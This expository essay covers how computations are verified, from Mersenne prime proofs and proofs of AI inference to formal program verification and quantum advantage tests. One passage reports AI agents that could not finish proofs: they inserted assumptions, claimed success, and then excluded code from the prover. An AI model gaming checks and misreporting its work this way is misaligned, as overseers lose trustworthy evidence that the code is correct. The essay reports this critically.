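The volunteer sends the value z from halfway through the calculation. The claim now has two halves: T/2 squarings lead from x to z, and another T/2 lead from z to y. If y is wrong, at least one half must be false. Checking both would save nothing, so the verifier picks a random number r and merges them into one claim:

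$$\left(x^r z\right)^{2^{T/2}}=z^r y$$

If both halves are true, so is the merged claim, because T/2 squarings turn xʳ into zʳ and z into y. If either half is false, the merged claim is usually false. Each step halves the number of squarings left to check.

For example, the first four squarings in the test of 127 lead from 3 to 71, and the value halfway is 81. With r = 3, the new starting value is 3³ × 81, which leaves a remainder of 28 when divided by 127, and the new final value is 81³ × 71, which leaves 103. The verifier now has to check only two squarings, 28 → 22 → 103.

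Twenty-seven halvings would reduce 136 million squarings to about one. Stopping after eight would leave 1/256 of them, or 0.4 per cent. GIMPS announced in September 2020 that verifying a proof takes less than 0.5 per cent of the work of a second test, and that this would nearly double the project's output in the long run. But the halfway values are as long as the number being tested, so volunteers upload several hundred megabytes after each test.

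In April 2021 GIMPS stopped assigning new Lucas–Lehmer tests to volunteers, but it still had years of old results to check. It took until September 2025 to confirm that it had missed no Mersenne primes smaller than one it had found seven and a half years earlier. When a test reports a probable prime, GIMPS still runs full tests with different programs on different hardware. These reports are so rare that the extra tests add little work.

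*Certifying Giant Nonprimes*, by Hoffmann, Hubáček and colleagues, shows that GIMPS's proofs reliably catch accidental errors but offer no guarantee against a dishonest volunteer, because squaring a number removes a wrong minus sign. This contradicts GIMPS's own description, which says that nobody can fake the proofs.

Suppose a volunteer wrongly claims that the four squarings from 3 give −71, which is 56 modulo 127, and sends −81 as the halfway value. With r = 3, the merged claim starts at −28 and still ends at 103. This claim is true because −28 and 28 have the same square. The trick works whenever r is odd and could make the project reject a real prime.

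According to Hoffmann and colleagues, people at GIMPS knew of this weakness and used the proofs mainly to catch hardware errors. The paper repairs the method for another family, the Proth numbers, which have the form k·2ⁿ + 1 with k odd. For a Proth number with about nine million digits, proving and verifying together take 1,341 times fewer multiplications than repeating the test.

### What it costs to prove a neural network's output

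The GIMPS proof takes little computation because the whole test repeats one operation. A neural network performs many different operations, and the prover has to account for the result of each. When Sable proves that a model with 32 billion weights processed 16,384 tokens (words or parts of words), it commits to about 600 billion numbers and makes about 700 billion table lookups. The proofs also use field elements of 31 to 256 bits, which are larger than the 8- or 16-bit numbers that AI chips are built for.

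In 2024, the system zkLLM took just under 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on a smaller model as a baseline. Two much faster systems, Sable and FlashProve, appeared in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes FlashProve, which the AI company Anthropic built with outside collaborators.

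| System | Model size (weights) | Proving time, one GPU | Proof size | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 s for one inference | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB (141 MB) | 19 s |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, of which about 17 billion are active for each token | about 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches | 18.8 MB | 17 s |

These figures aren't directly comparable, because the models, hardware and security levels differ. FlashProve's time is an average over a batch of 24 requests, which it proves together at about 110 tokens per second, taking nearly four minutes per batch. Verification took 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one. The provider first needs about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and that commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.

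Solberg reports that a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request at public GPU prices. Help Net Security reports an overhead of about 72 times for FlashProve, rising to 94 at the heaviest load. Each system's developers measured it themselves, and the two groups used different baselines.

Even so, progress has been fast. *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026) still described a single server as typically limited to computations of about 100 million gates, or elementary operations. Anthropic reported that an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the model used for FlashProve, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). The company Attestable claims at least 53 tokens per second on a model with 31 billion weights but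 hasn't published its code.

Proofs of training still take longer. According to the survey by Xia and colleagues, proving one fine-tuning step on a model with 3 to 13 billion weights takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

An overhead of 50 or 90 times is too high for routine use, but an auditor doesn't need a proof of every reply. Suppose a provider secretly uses a cheaper model for one reply in ten. If the auditor picks about 30 replies at random after the provider has sent them and demands a proof of each, there is a 95 per cent chance that the provider will be unable to prove at least one. Proving one reply in 100 would add roughly 40 to 95 per cent to the provider's computing. Random checks would probably miss a provider who cheats on only a few important replies.

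### What a valid proof covers

Sable and FlashProve both prove statements about an integer version of a model, not the original. Neural networks normally compute with rounded fractions, and the result can depend on the order of operations. A proof needs an exactly defined function, so both use whole numbers instead and specify every rounding step.

The integer version of a model often behaves differently from the original. On a set of Wikipedia articles, the integer version of Sable's main model had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions, and its perplexity was 8.3 per cent higher. The integer versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, so the loss of quality may be small.

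FlashProve's integer model disagreed with the original model at 6.8 per cent of positions on one set of text and 9.4 per cent on another. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the integer model's first choice at every position. This is unsurprising, because if each token had an independent 6.8 per cent chance of differing, a 100-token reply would match throughout less than once in 1,000 times. A provider that wants to prove the exact replies it sends therefore has to generate them with the integer model from the start.

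A user also has to check which part of the reply the proof covers. FlashProve's main benchmark checks only one generated token per request. An optional mode checks every token, but its rule is looser than requiring each token to be the model's first choice. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, which chat services often use to choose among likely tokens, and it accepts a reply that the provider cut short. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many real conversations contain. Sable's proofs cover the whole reply, including where it stops and any random choices, for up to 16,384 tokens.

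FlashProve has the advantage of hiding the weights. Its proofs are zero-knowledge, meaning the verifier learns that the statement is true but nothing else about the secret data. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would expose a closed model. He therefore recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public, and for auditors who can handle such large files.

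The proof ties a reply to a fingerprint of the weights, so the user must also know which model the fingerprint belongs to. With Sable, anyone can recalculate the fingerprint from a model's published weights. If the weights are secret, users have to rely on someone else to identify the model, such as an outside evaluator who received proofs with the same fingerprint while testing it.

The verifying program is also part of the trusted base. Anthropic's team used the proof assistant Lean to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound, and wrote a slow verifier in Lean that accepts only statements the theorem covers. Most users would run a faster C++ verifier, which has no such proof, though the two verifiers agreed on every test. The team also warns that the paper, the Lean version and the working code may not match exactly, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

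A valid proof doesn't show that the stated program was the right one to run. If a cloud company runs the program that multiplies the shopping tables entry by entry, it can supply a valid proof that the program outputs 5, 12, 21 and 32. Likewise, if a language model tells a patient the wrong dose of a medicine, the provider can prove that the model produced that reply as easily as it could for a correct one.

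## Proving a program correct for every input

Checking whether a program is correct, and not just whether it ran, requires comparing it with its specification. Testing does this for a selection of inputs, and a checker does it for one output at a time. Formal verification uses proof to cover every allowed input.

### Turing's factorial routine

Turing presented one of the first such proofs in Cambridge on 24 June 1949, at the inaugural conference for the EDSAC computer. He proposed that programmers write down what should be true of the stored values at various points in a program. Someone else could then check these statements one at a time and conclude that the whole program is correct. According to the Turing Archive's *AMT/B/8*, the printed paper contained several transcription errors, which F. L. Morris and C. B. Jones corrected in 1984.

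His example calculates n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, using only addition. By convention 0! is 1. The modern version by Filliâtre, in *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*, starts with r = 0 and u = 1 and repeats three steps as long as r is less than n:

1. Copy u to v.
2. Add v to u, r times.
3. Add 1 to r.

It then returns u. For n = 4, u takes the values 1, 1, 2, 6 and 24.

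The precondition is what must be true of the input, here that n is a non-negative whole number. The postcondition is what must be true at the end, here that the result is n!. The proof connects them with an invariant, a statement that is true every time the program is about to test whether to repeat the loop. Here the invariant is that 0 ≤ r ≤ n and u = r!.

- **Start.** At first r = 0 and u = 1, and 0! = 1, so the invariant holds.
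- **One pass.** Suppose the invariant holds and r is less than n. Step 2 turns u into r! + r × r!, which is (r + 1) × r!, or (r + 1)!. Step 3 then adds 1 to r, so u = r! again, and r is still at most n.
- **End.** The loop stops when r is no longer less than n. By the invariant r is at most n, so r = n and u = n!.

Step 2 is itself a loop, with a counter s that starts at 1. Its invariant is u = s × v, because each pass adds v to u and 1 to s. The loop stops when s = r + 1, so u is then (r + 1) × v, the value used above.

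The proof must also show termination, meaning that the program eventually stops. On each pass of the outer loop, n − r falls by 1. It is a whole number that can't go below zero, so the loop stops after n passes. If a programmer left out step 3, r would stay at 0 and the program would run for ever on any positive n without returning an answer, right or wrong.

Wiedijk, in *A large routine*, points out that Turing had these ideas twenty years before Tony Hoare developed a logic for them in 1969. Hoare's rule for loops is

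$$\frac{\{I\wedge b\}\;S\;\{I\}}{\{I\}\;\textbf{while}\;b\;\textbf{do}\;S\;\{I\wedge\neg b\}}$$

where {P} S {Q} means that if P holds before S runs, and S finishes, then Q holds afterwards. If one pass of the loop body S preserves the invariant I whenever the loop condition b is true, then after the loop I still holds and b is false.

Filliâtre's proof is about whole numbers of unlimited size. Wiedijk also gives the routine in C, using a number type that takes up 32 bits on most computers. The largest such number is 2,147,483,647, so 12! fits but 13!, which is 6,227,020,800, doesn't. A typical machine drops the higher bits and returns 1,932,053,504. The proof is correct but doesn't apply to the C program, whose proof would need the extra precondition that n is at most 12.

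For larger programs, a verification tool generates the logical statements that need proof and passes them to automatic solvers. When the solvers fail, people write the proof in a proof assistant such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq).

### Where errors remained in verified systems

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that it translates correctly. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) states the theorem: if CompCert successfully compiles a program that does nothing C leaves undefined, the assembly code behaves as the source code does.

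By 2011, Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, had found 325 bugs in C compilers. Many of those in GCC and LLVM, two widely used compilers, were in the optimisers, which rewrite programs to run faster. Csmith found none in CompCert's verified optimiser, even after six years of processor time. CompCert does fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM, which may explain some of the difference, but every other compiler tested had optimiser bugs.

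Csmith found wrong translations in a part of CompCert that the proof didn't cover. One program checked whether −1 was at most another value, which was always 0 or 1. The result should have been true, but the code CompCert generated treated −1 as a huge positive number and returned false. The main developer responded by extending the verified part.

Later bugs were also in code that the proof did not cover. The verified part of CompCert produces a list of instructions, and unverified code expands some of them and prints them all as text. Monniaux and Boulmé describe an error in how this code expanded a memory-copying operation, which produced wrong code on four kinds of processor without warning. In another case, the printing code put the arguments of a rarely used arithmetic instruction in the wrong order.

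seL4 has a similar record. It is a kernel, the part of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs apart. The project reports no functional defects in the kernel's 10,000 lines of verified code since finishing the proof in 2009, but it reports small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. This is the developers' own account, though the kernel has been in use for over a decade.

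Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). In each, several servers keep copies of the same data and follow a protocol to keep the copies consistent. The researchers found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols, which are hard to get right.

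| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before saving the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's tools could pass an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification didn't require a server to ignore repeated requests |

Most of the 11 bugs arose because the verified code relied on a false assumption about its surroundings. Chapar's proof, for example, assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. One Verdi server crashed inside code generated from the verified program, because the proof did not cover how much memory the code would use.

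IronFleet's servers ignored repeated requests, although the specification didn't require them to. Fonseca and colleagues removed this feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they already knew about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include the feature. Verification would not have protected a user who expected the feature if a later programmer had broken it by accident.

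### When AI agents write the code or the proof

*Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) noted considerable disagreement about whether verification is practical outside a few expensive, life-critical projects. AI agents have since made both code and proofs much cheaper to produce. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic built with AI agents in two weeks, without proving it correct.

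Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI agents write and verify almost 78,000 lines of security software. Writing and verifying one encryption method, FrodoKEM, took about six hours of his supervision, while a junior developer had needed six weeks for comparable work. The verification tool confirmed all 49,280 statements that needed proof. For most modules, however, these proofs ruled out only errors such as reading beyond the end of a list, and didn't show that the module computes the right function.

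Two of the surviving defects show the difference. The agent's FrodoKEM code packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest of FrodoKEM's several sizes. Known-answer tests for the larger sizes exposed the mistake. In a program for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the agent swapped two of the four values from which both sides calculate their secret keys. When the program connected to OpenSSH, which was written separately, the connection seemed to start normally, but the first encrypted message failed. Two copies of the agent's program would have communicated without error because both would have made the same swap.

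The agents also tried to bypass the prover. When one couldn't prove some statements, it inserted instructions to assume them and reported success. Philipp noticed and banned this, but agents later excluded code from the proof in many places instead. He couldn't automatically block these exclusions, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to be excluded.

Another group of AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. This theorem would also hold for a program that left the data unchanged, but such a program would fail zlib's test suite, which lean-zip passed according to Lean (2026).

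kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, set an AI agent to attack lean-zip. In 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in the application's own code, but it did find two bugs outside the proof. Both involved a 156-byte file with a false statement of its own size. One bug was in the part that reads archive files, which nobody had verified. It believed the false size, asked for more memory than the computer had, and crashed.

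The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. If n was the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped around to 23, much as 13! did above, and the program could then write far beyond the space it had reserved.

In a third project, people had written the program and AI agents wrote most of the proof. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a 6,657-line kernel, in 102 days, with a proof of about 1.6 million lines. They designed the overall method themselves, and their instructions to the agents were three times as long as their paper. They also found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it.

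One of their theorems is that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can output only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. A system that never printed anything would also satisfy this theorem, since the proof doesn't cover termination or progress. Kaashoek and Zeldovich suggest running the system to check that it prints the words.

### The trusted base of seL4

Every one of these proofs depends on a trusted base. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the assumptions for that kernel:

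| Part | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines on ARM processors, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct |
| Hardware | The processor works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it |
| Hardware management | The assembly code handles the processor's caches correctly, and this doesn't change what the kernel does |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines load the kernel and put it in a correct starting state |
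| Virtual memory | The developers found all the conditions under which the kernel's own memory behaves normally |
| Other devices | No disk or network device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel |
| Side channels | The model includes every way in which secrets could leak |
| Logic | The axioms behind the proof don't contradict each other |
| Prover | Isabelle checked this proof correctly |

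The developers know that the assumption about side channels is false. It affects only the proof that secrets don't leak, which doesn't rule out a program learning a secret by timing the kernel. The compiler isn't on the list because, on some processors, automatic tools prove that the machine code matches the C code. The specification also has to describe what users want.

A longer proof can remove items from such a list. The xv6 proof is about the exact bytes that the processor executes, so it covers the boot code and the assembly code and doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. It also covers devices that write directly to memory. But it depends on a much more detailed model of the computer. Kaashoek and Zeldovich took the processor model from the organisation that maintains the RISC-V standard, and wrote the model of memory, disk and other devices themselves. They found and fixed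 a bug in the official processor model, which is part of the trusted base. A similar error that doesn't interfere with the proof could go unnoticed.

### Can a proof that nobody reads earn belief?

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published the best-known attack on program proofs, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, explained it to each other, simplified it and used the result in other work, any of which may expose a mistake. Nobody does this with proofs about programs, they said, because those proofs are long and dull, so program proofs can't earn belief the way mathematical proofs do.

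De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that people wouldn't read the proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich say that they don't need to inspect their 1.6 million lines, because Rocq has checked them. The usual reply to De Millo, Lipton and Perlis is that finding a proof and checking it are separate jobs. A person, a solver or an AI agent may find the proof by any method, but a small program, the proof checker, has to accept every step. To trust the proof, users in practice need to trust only the checker, which is short enough for experts to read and has already checked thousands of other proofs. Lean has several proof checkers, written separately in C++, Rust and Lean itself, so a user can run a proof through more than one.

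CompCert and seL4 support this reply, since their proofs are unread, yet the verified parts have been remarkably free of errors. Lipton's own blog reproduced the CompCert finding in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019). The social process now applies to the proof checker and the specification, which people still have to read.

Even small proof checkers have errors. Monniaux and Boulmé cite a rate of about one critical bug a year in Coq. They think CompCert's developers are highly unlikely to exploit one by accident in a way that hides a compiler error from both readers and tests. That is a reasonable view of people who want their compiler to work, but it is less reassuring when the proofs come from an AI agent that tries anything the prover will accept, as Philipp's agent did.

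A proof assistant can accept a false proof even when its proof checker is sound. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a case in Lean, which can save time by running compiled code and taking the result as an extra axiom. Lean has a function that extracts part of a text. If the part starts at an enormous position, the function's definition gives an empty text, but its compiled code returned the whole text. The security company's researchers used this mismatch to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so they could then "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, and that list would have included the extra one. Lean's developers fixed the error within days.

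### Proofs, machines and the world

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof shows what follows from axioms about an abstract machine. We can only find out by observation whether a physical machine satisfies those axioms, and observation can't give the certainty of a proof. A small proof checker doesn't help here, because it too runs on a physical machine.

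Many computer scientists were angry with Fetzer, partly because they thought nobody had claimed otherwise. seL4's developers accept his point. They write that some assumptions about the physical world always remain, and that their proof doesn't apply if the hardware is faulty or a cosmic ray changes the memory.

But a proof greatly reduces what people have to find out by observation. They no longer need evidence that the program works on untested inputs, only that the processor follows its instruction model. That model is the kind of tested theory that Horsman and colleagues require of any computer.

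Brian Cantwell Smith argued in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) that no proof can show that a program's model of the world fits the world. Programmers work from a model that leaves most of the world out, and a proof can show only that the program fits that model. His example was an American radar station in Greenland, which in October 1960 reported a large Soviet missile attack after detecting the rising moon. A proof that the software met its specification would not have prevented the alarm if the specification omitted the moon.

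Developers can look for some of these omissions. seL4's developers test their verified code, partly to check that the specification matches what they intended. Fonseca and colleagues recommend breaking a program on purpose and running the verification again, as they did with IronFleet. If the broken program still passes, the specification is probably missing something. This method can't reveal a requirement the programmers never thought of, such as accounting for the moon, because the program has no code for that requirement that they could remove.

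## Randomised programs and quantum computers

Turing's factorial routine returns 24 for n = 4 every time. But many useful programs make some choices at random, as Freivalds' test does when it picks a vector. Two runs of such a program on the same input may take different steps, or even give different answers, although nothing has gone wrong.

Most randomised programs make choices that only look random. The program starts from a number called a seed and uses a fixed rule to calculate the numbers that follow. For example, a simple rule might multiply the last number by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after division by 16. Starting from the seed 7, it produces 6, 1, 8 and 11. If the seed is one of the recorded conditions, the program is deterministic, and anyone who knows the seed can replay the run and compare the results.

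Some devices get their randomness from a physical process such as electrical noise. If an ordinary program reads random bits from such a device, an engineer can store the bits and feed them in again to repeat the run. An engineer can't repeat a quantum computer's run this way, because the randomness arises when the machine measures its result. Two runs that differ may both be right, so the mismatch doesn't reveal a fault.

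### Repeating a randomised decision

A program that makes random choices can still answer a question very reliably. The Miller–Rabin test, which dates from around 1980, decides whether a number is prime. For example, if 91 were prime, then for any whole number a from 1 to 90, a⁹⁰ would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 91. Since a⁹⁰ is the square of a⁴⁵, and the only square roots of 1 modulo a prime are 1 and −1, a⁴⁵ would have to leave a remainder of 1 or 90 (which is −1 modulo 91).

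The program picks a at random. If it picks 2, it finds that 2⁴⁵ leaves 57, which proves that 91 isn't prime. If it picks 9, it is misled. 9³ is 729, or 8 × 91 + 1, so 9⁴⁵ leaves 1 and 91 passes. Of the 90 possible values of a, 18 let 91 pass. (For some other numbers, the program can halve the exponent several times, and it checks the remainder at each stage.)

For any odd composite number above 9, at most a quarter of the values let it pass. If the program picks k values independently, a composite number passes every round with probability at most

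$$4^{-k}$$

For 20 rounds, the chance that the test calls a composite number prime is less than one in a trillion. It never makes the opposite error, so an answer of "composite" is always right.

As with tests on random inputs, the bound applies to the chance that a composite number passes, which is different from the chance that a number that passes is composite. Suppose a user tries 1,000 numbers and only one is prime. In the worst case, about 250 of the other 999 pass a single round, so most of the numbers that pass are composite. If a number passes 20 rounds, the chance that it is composite is below one in a billion.

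The rounds must also use fresh random choices. A program that always tests with the values 2, 3, 5 and 7 will report on every run that 3,215,031,751 is prime, although it equals 151 × 751 × 28,351. Someone who knows which values a program will use can look for a composite number that passes the test for all of them.

Some randomised programs answer yes or no, and either answer can be wrong. If each run is wrong with probability at most 1/3, the majority answer from n independent runs is wrong with probability at most $e^{-n/18}$. With 251 runs, this is below one in a million. Many quantum algorithms can also be wrong with either answer, and their users rely on the same majority vote.

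### When the correct output is a sample

Repetition helps when the question has one right answer. Some devices are instead meant to produce each possible output with a stated probability. If a device is supposed to roll a fair die, any number from 1 to 6 is a correct output. A hundred 6s in a row would be strong evidence of a fault, but no single roll would be wrong. The specification describes the distribution, meaning the probabilities of all the outputs, so a tester needs many outputs to check it.

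A few hundred rolls of a die reveal any large bias, but bias is harder to detect when there are many possible outputs. Suppose a device should pick evenly among N strings but secretly uses only half of them. A tester who doesn't know which half sees mostly new strings either way, and can notice the fault only from repeats, which are twice as common if half the strings are missing. Among s samples there are about s²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/N if the device works correctly or 2/N if it uses only half the strings. The tester therefore needs on the order of √N samples to tell the two cases apart.

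Hangleiter, Kliesch and colleagues (2018), in *Sample complexity of device-independently certified "quantum supremacy"*, analysed the general problem. Their tester treats the device as a black box and must usually accept it if its distribution is exactly right. The tester must usually reject it if the differences between the actual and the correct probabilities, added up over all outputs, exceed a tolerance ε. For any target distribution, a number of samples on the order of

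$$\frac{\sqrt{N}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

is enough, and an even distribution requires that many. For strings of 100 bits, √N is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. At a million samples per second, collecting them would take 36 years, and a tolerance of 0.1 would multiply that by 100.

For the random quantum circuits described below, Hangleiter and colleagues proved a smaller minimum number of samples, which grows with the fourth root of N and so still doubles with every four extra bits. This minimum holds even if the tester has unlimited computing power and a full list of the correct probabilities. The difficulty comes from the number of nearly equal probabilities, not from any quantum effect. A laptop can easily produce 100 random bits at a time, but nobody can test their distribution from the outputs alone either.

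### Factoring checks itself

A quantum computer stores its data in qubits. The state of n qubits assigns a number called an amplitude to each of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits. The program, or circuit, is a series of operations called gates that change the amplitudes. When the machine measures the qubits, it returns one string, with a probability equal to the squared size of its amplitude. Unlike ordinary probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so contributions that reach the same string by different routes can cancel out.

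The output of a quantum computer is therefore a sample, but for some problems the user can check the answer without testing the distribution. The best-known example is Peter Shor's algorithm for finding the factors of a number. To factor 91, the user might pick 2 and look for the smallest positive exponent n for which 2ⁿ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 91. The quantum part returns random numbers from which an ordinary computer can usually work out that n is 12. Half of 12 is 6, and 2⁶ is 64. The numbers on either side of 64 are 63, which shares the factor 7 with 91, and 65, which shares the factor 13. The user can confirm these factors by multiplying 7 by 13 to get 91.

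If noise spoils a run, the factors won't multiply to 91, and the user tries again. Hangleiter and colleagues point out that the numbers from the quantum part are spread over too many possibilities for anyone to test their distribution, but the user needs only the factors. Multiplying the factors doesn't show that a quantum computer found them. Showing that would require factoring a number too large for any ordinary computer to factor.

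Existing quantum computers can't break real encryption. Hangleiter (2026), in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, estimates that this would take a few thousand logical qubits and billions of gates. A logical qubit is spread over several physical qubits to protect it from errors. Current processors have at most a few hundred physical qubits and can run thousands of gates before noise overwhelms the result.

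### Scoring random circuits

To show that a quantum computer can already do something no ordinary computer can, physicists chose a task that suits noisy machines. In random circuit sampling, the experimenter draws a circuit at random, and the machine has to return strings with the probabilities that the circuit defines. The task has almost no practical use. It also has no equivalent of multiplying the factors, so experimenters calculate a score:

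$$F=2^n\langle P(x)\rangle-1$$

Here n is the number of qubits and P(x) is the probability that a perfect machine would return the string x. The brackets mean the average over the strings that the real machine returned. A machine that follows the circuit returns likely strings more often, which raises the average.

Suppose a circuit on two qubits should return 00 with probability 2/3, 01 and 10 with probability 1/6 each, and never 11. Four devices would score as follows.

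| How the device picks its output | Average P(x) | F |
|---|---|---|
| With the correct probabilities | 0.5 | 1 |
| Evenly among the four strings | 0.25 | 0 |
| Correctly in 1 run out of 500, otherwise evenly | 0.2505 | 0.002 |
| Always 00 | 0.667 | 1.67 |

For large random circuits, too, a perfect machine scores very close to 1 and a source of uniformly random bits scores 0. In 2019 Google reported a score of about 0.002 for a processor with 53 qubits. The device in the third row, which produces a correct sample in one run out of 500 and noise in the rest, would score roughly the same. Such a low score is unsurprising given the processor's error rates. According to Hangleiter, about 0.6 per cent of its two-qubit gates and 4 per cent of its measurements went wrong. With some 430 such gates and 53 measurements, fewer than 1 per cent of runs would have neither kind of error.

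Such a small score can still be statistically significant. With s samples, its standard error is about 1/√s, so 250,000 samples give an error of 0.002 and 25 million give 0.0002. Estimating the score takes far fewer samples than testing the whole distribution, because the score measures only one property of it.

The score is hard to calculate because it requires P(x). The direct method stores an amplitude for every string. For 53 qubits that is 2⁵³ numbers, or 72 petabytes at 8 bytes each, and every extra qubit doubles it. Other methods use less memory, but experimenters deliberately design circuits for which P(x) is hard to calculate, and for those circuits the work grows exponentially with circuit size under all known methods.

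Google and later groups therefore estimated the scores of their hardest circuits indirectly. They measured smaller circuits, or circuits of the same size with a simpler structure, and extrapolated. Classical methods have since improved enough for other researchers to calculate the 2019 experiment's score directly, and it agrees with Google's estimate. Google had estimated that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years to produce similar samples. Two years later researchers had done it, and Hangleiter reports that it now takes minutes. He knows of no classical simulation of the larger experiments that followed.

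### Why a good score can mislead

In the example, the device that always returns 00 outscores a perfect one, although it ignores the circuit. This trick is harder with 53 qubits, because a cheat must first find a likely string. But a program can raise the score without simulating the whole circuit. In *Limitations of Linear Cross-Entropy as a Measure for Quantum Advantage* (2021), Gao, Kalinowski and colleagues describe an ordinary program that achieves scores comparable to the experiments' within seconds on desktop-scale hardware. Such programs remove some of the links between qubits, which splits the circuit into pieces small enough to simulate. The resulting samples are almost unrelated to those of the full circuit, but they keep enough of its pattern to produce a positive score.

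The experimenters wanted to know the fidelity, which measures how closely the state of the qubits just before measurement matches the ideal state. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 2⁻ⁿ for a random state of n qubits. Hangleiter explains that the score is a good guide to fidelity only if the noise per qubit is below a threshold that shrinks as the number of qubits grows. With stronger noise, the score can remain high while the fidelity becomes negligible. The noise in Google's first experiment was right at the threshold, and the noise in its later experiment was well below it. This analysis assumes that noise affects qubits locally and hardly depends on which circuit is running.

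Even a high fidelity doesn't guarantee that the strings were hard to produce. Hangleiter notes that a quantum state can have a fidelity of about 0.79 with the ideal one and still give uniformly random bits when measured in the usual way. He therefore defines the task more strictly, requiring the machine to produce a state that would give good samples whichever of several measurements the experimenter chose afterwards. Most of the experiments made only one kind of measurement, so one has to assume that the others would have worked as well.

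Hangleiter nevertheless thinks the experiments succeeded. Different extrapolations gave the same scores, and he compares the evidence to that for the Higgs boson, which also relied on models of the detectors. The comparison is fair for physicists who built the machine and have no reason to deceive themselves, but it gives much less assurance to a customer who rents a distant machine and receives only strings. In his informal poll, fewer than half of the researchers in the field believed that a quantum computer had yet outperformed ordinary computers.

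He also considers whether the score alone could rule out cheating. The scores of both the experiments and the imitations shrink by a constant factor with each layer of gates. On a scale where a larger number means faster shrinking, the best imitation is between 0.4 and 0.5 and the experiments are between 0.2 and 0.4. The experiments are ahead, but a better imitation could overtake them.

### Hiding tests among the computations

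A customer can get stronger evidence by mixing real work with tests that the machine's owner can't recognise. *Verifying BQP Computations on Noisy Devices with Minimal Overhead* (Leichtle, Music and colleagues, 2021) describes such a protocol for yes-or-no questions. The customer needs a small device that can prepare single qubits and send them to the machine.

The protocol uses a form of quantum computing in which the server links qubits together in a graph and then measures them one by one. The measurement angles determine what the program does. The client first colours the points of the graph so that no two linked points have the same colour. Two colours are enough for some graphs.

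1. The client secretly decides which rounds will be computations and which will be tests.
2. In a computation round, the client sends one qubit for each point, turned by a secret random angle. In a test round, the client picks a colour at random. The points of that colour receive traps, which are also qubits turned by secret angles. All other points receive dummies, which the client sets to 0 or 1 at random.
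3. The server links neighbouring qubits and measures each at the angle the client asks for. Because the client combines every angle with secret random values, the requests look equally random in both kinds of round.
4. The client checks the traps. Dummies don't become entangled with their neighbours, and every neighbour of a trap is a dummy, so each trap stays isolated. The client can therefore predict its result exactly.
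5. If too many test rounds fail, the client rejects everything. Otherwise the client accepts the majority answer from the computation rounds.

The limit on failed tests follows from the vote. Suppose an honest run gives the wrong answer with probability 1/3 and a dishonest server corrupts a fraction m of the computation rounds. The fraction of wrong answers is about m + (1 − m)/3, which reaches one half when m = 1/4, so the server must corrupt at least a quarter of these rounds to change the result. It can't tell tests from computation rounds, so it also corrupts about a quarter of the tests. With two colours, at least one of the two kinds of test detects any harmful interference, so at least half of the corrupted tests fail. A server that can change the result therefore fails about one test in eight or more, and the client has to set the limit below that.

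The probability of accepting a wrong answer falls exponentially as the numbers of computation and test rounds increase. Hiding a single computation round among n − 1 test rounds would not be enough, because a server that corrupted one round at random would corrupt the computation with probability 1/n.

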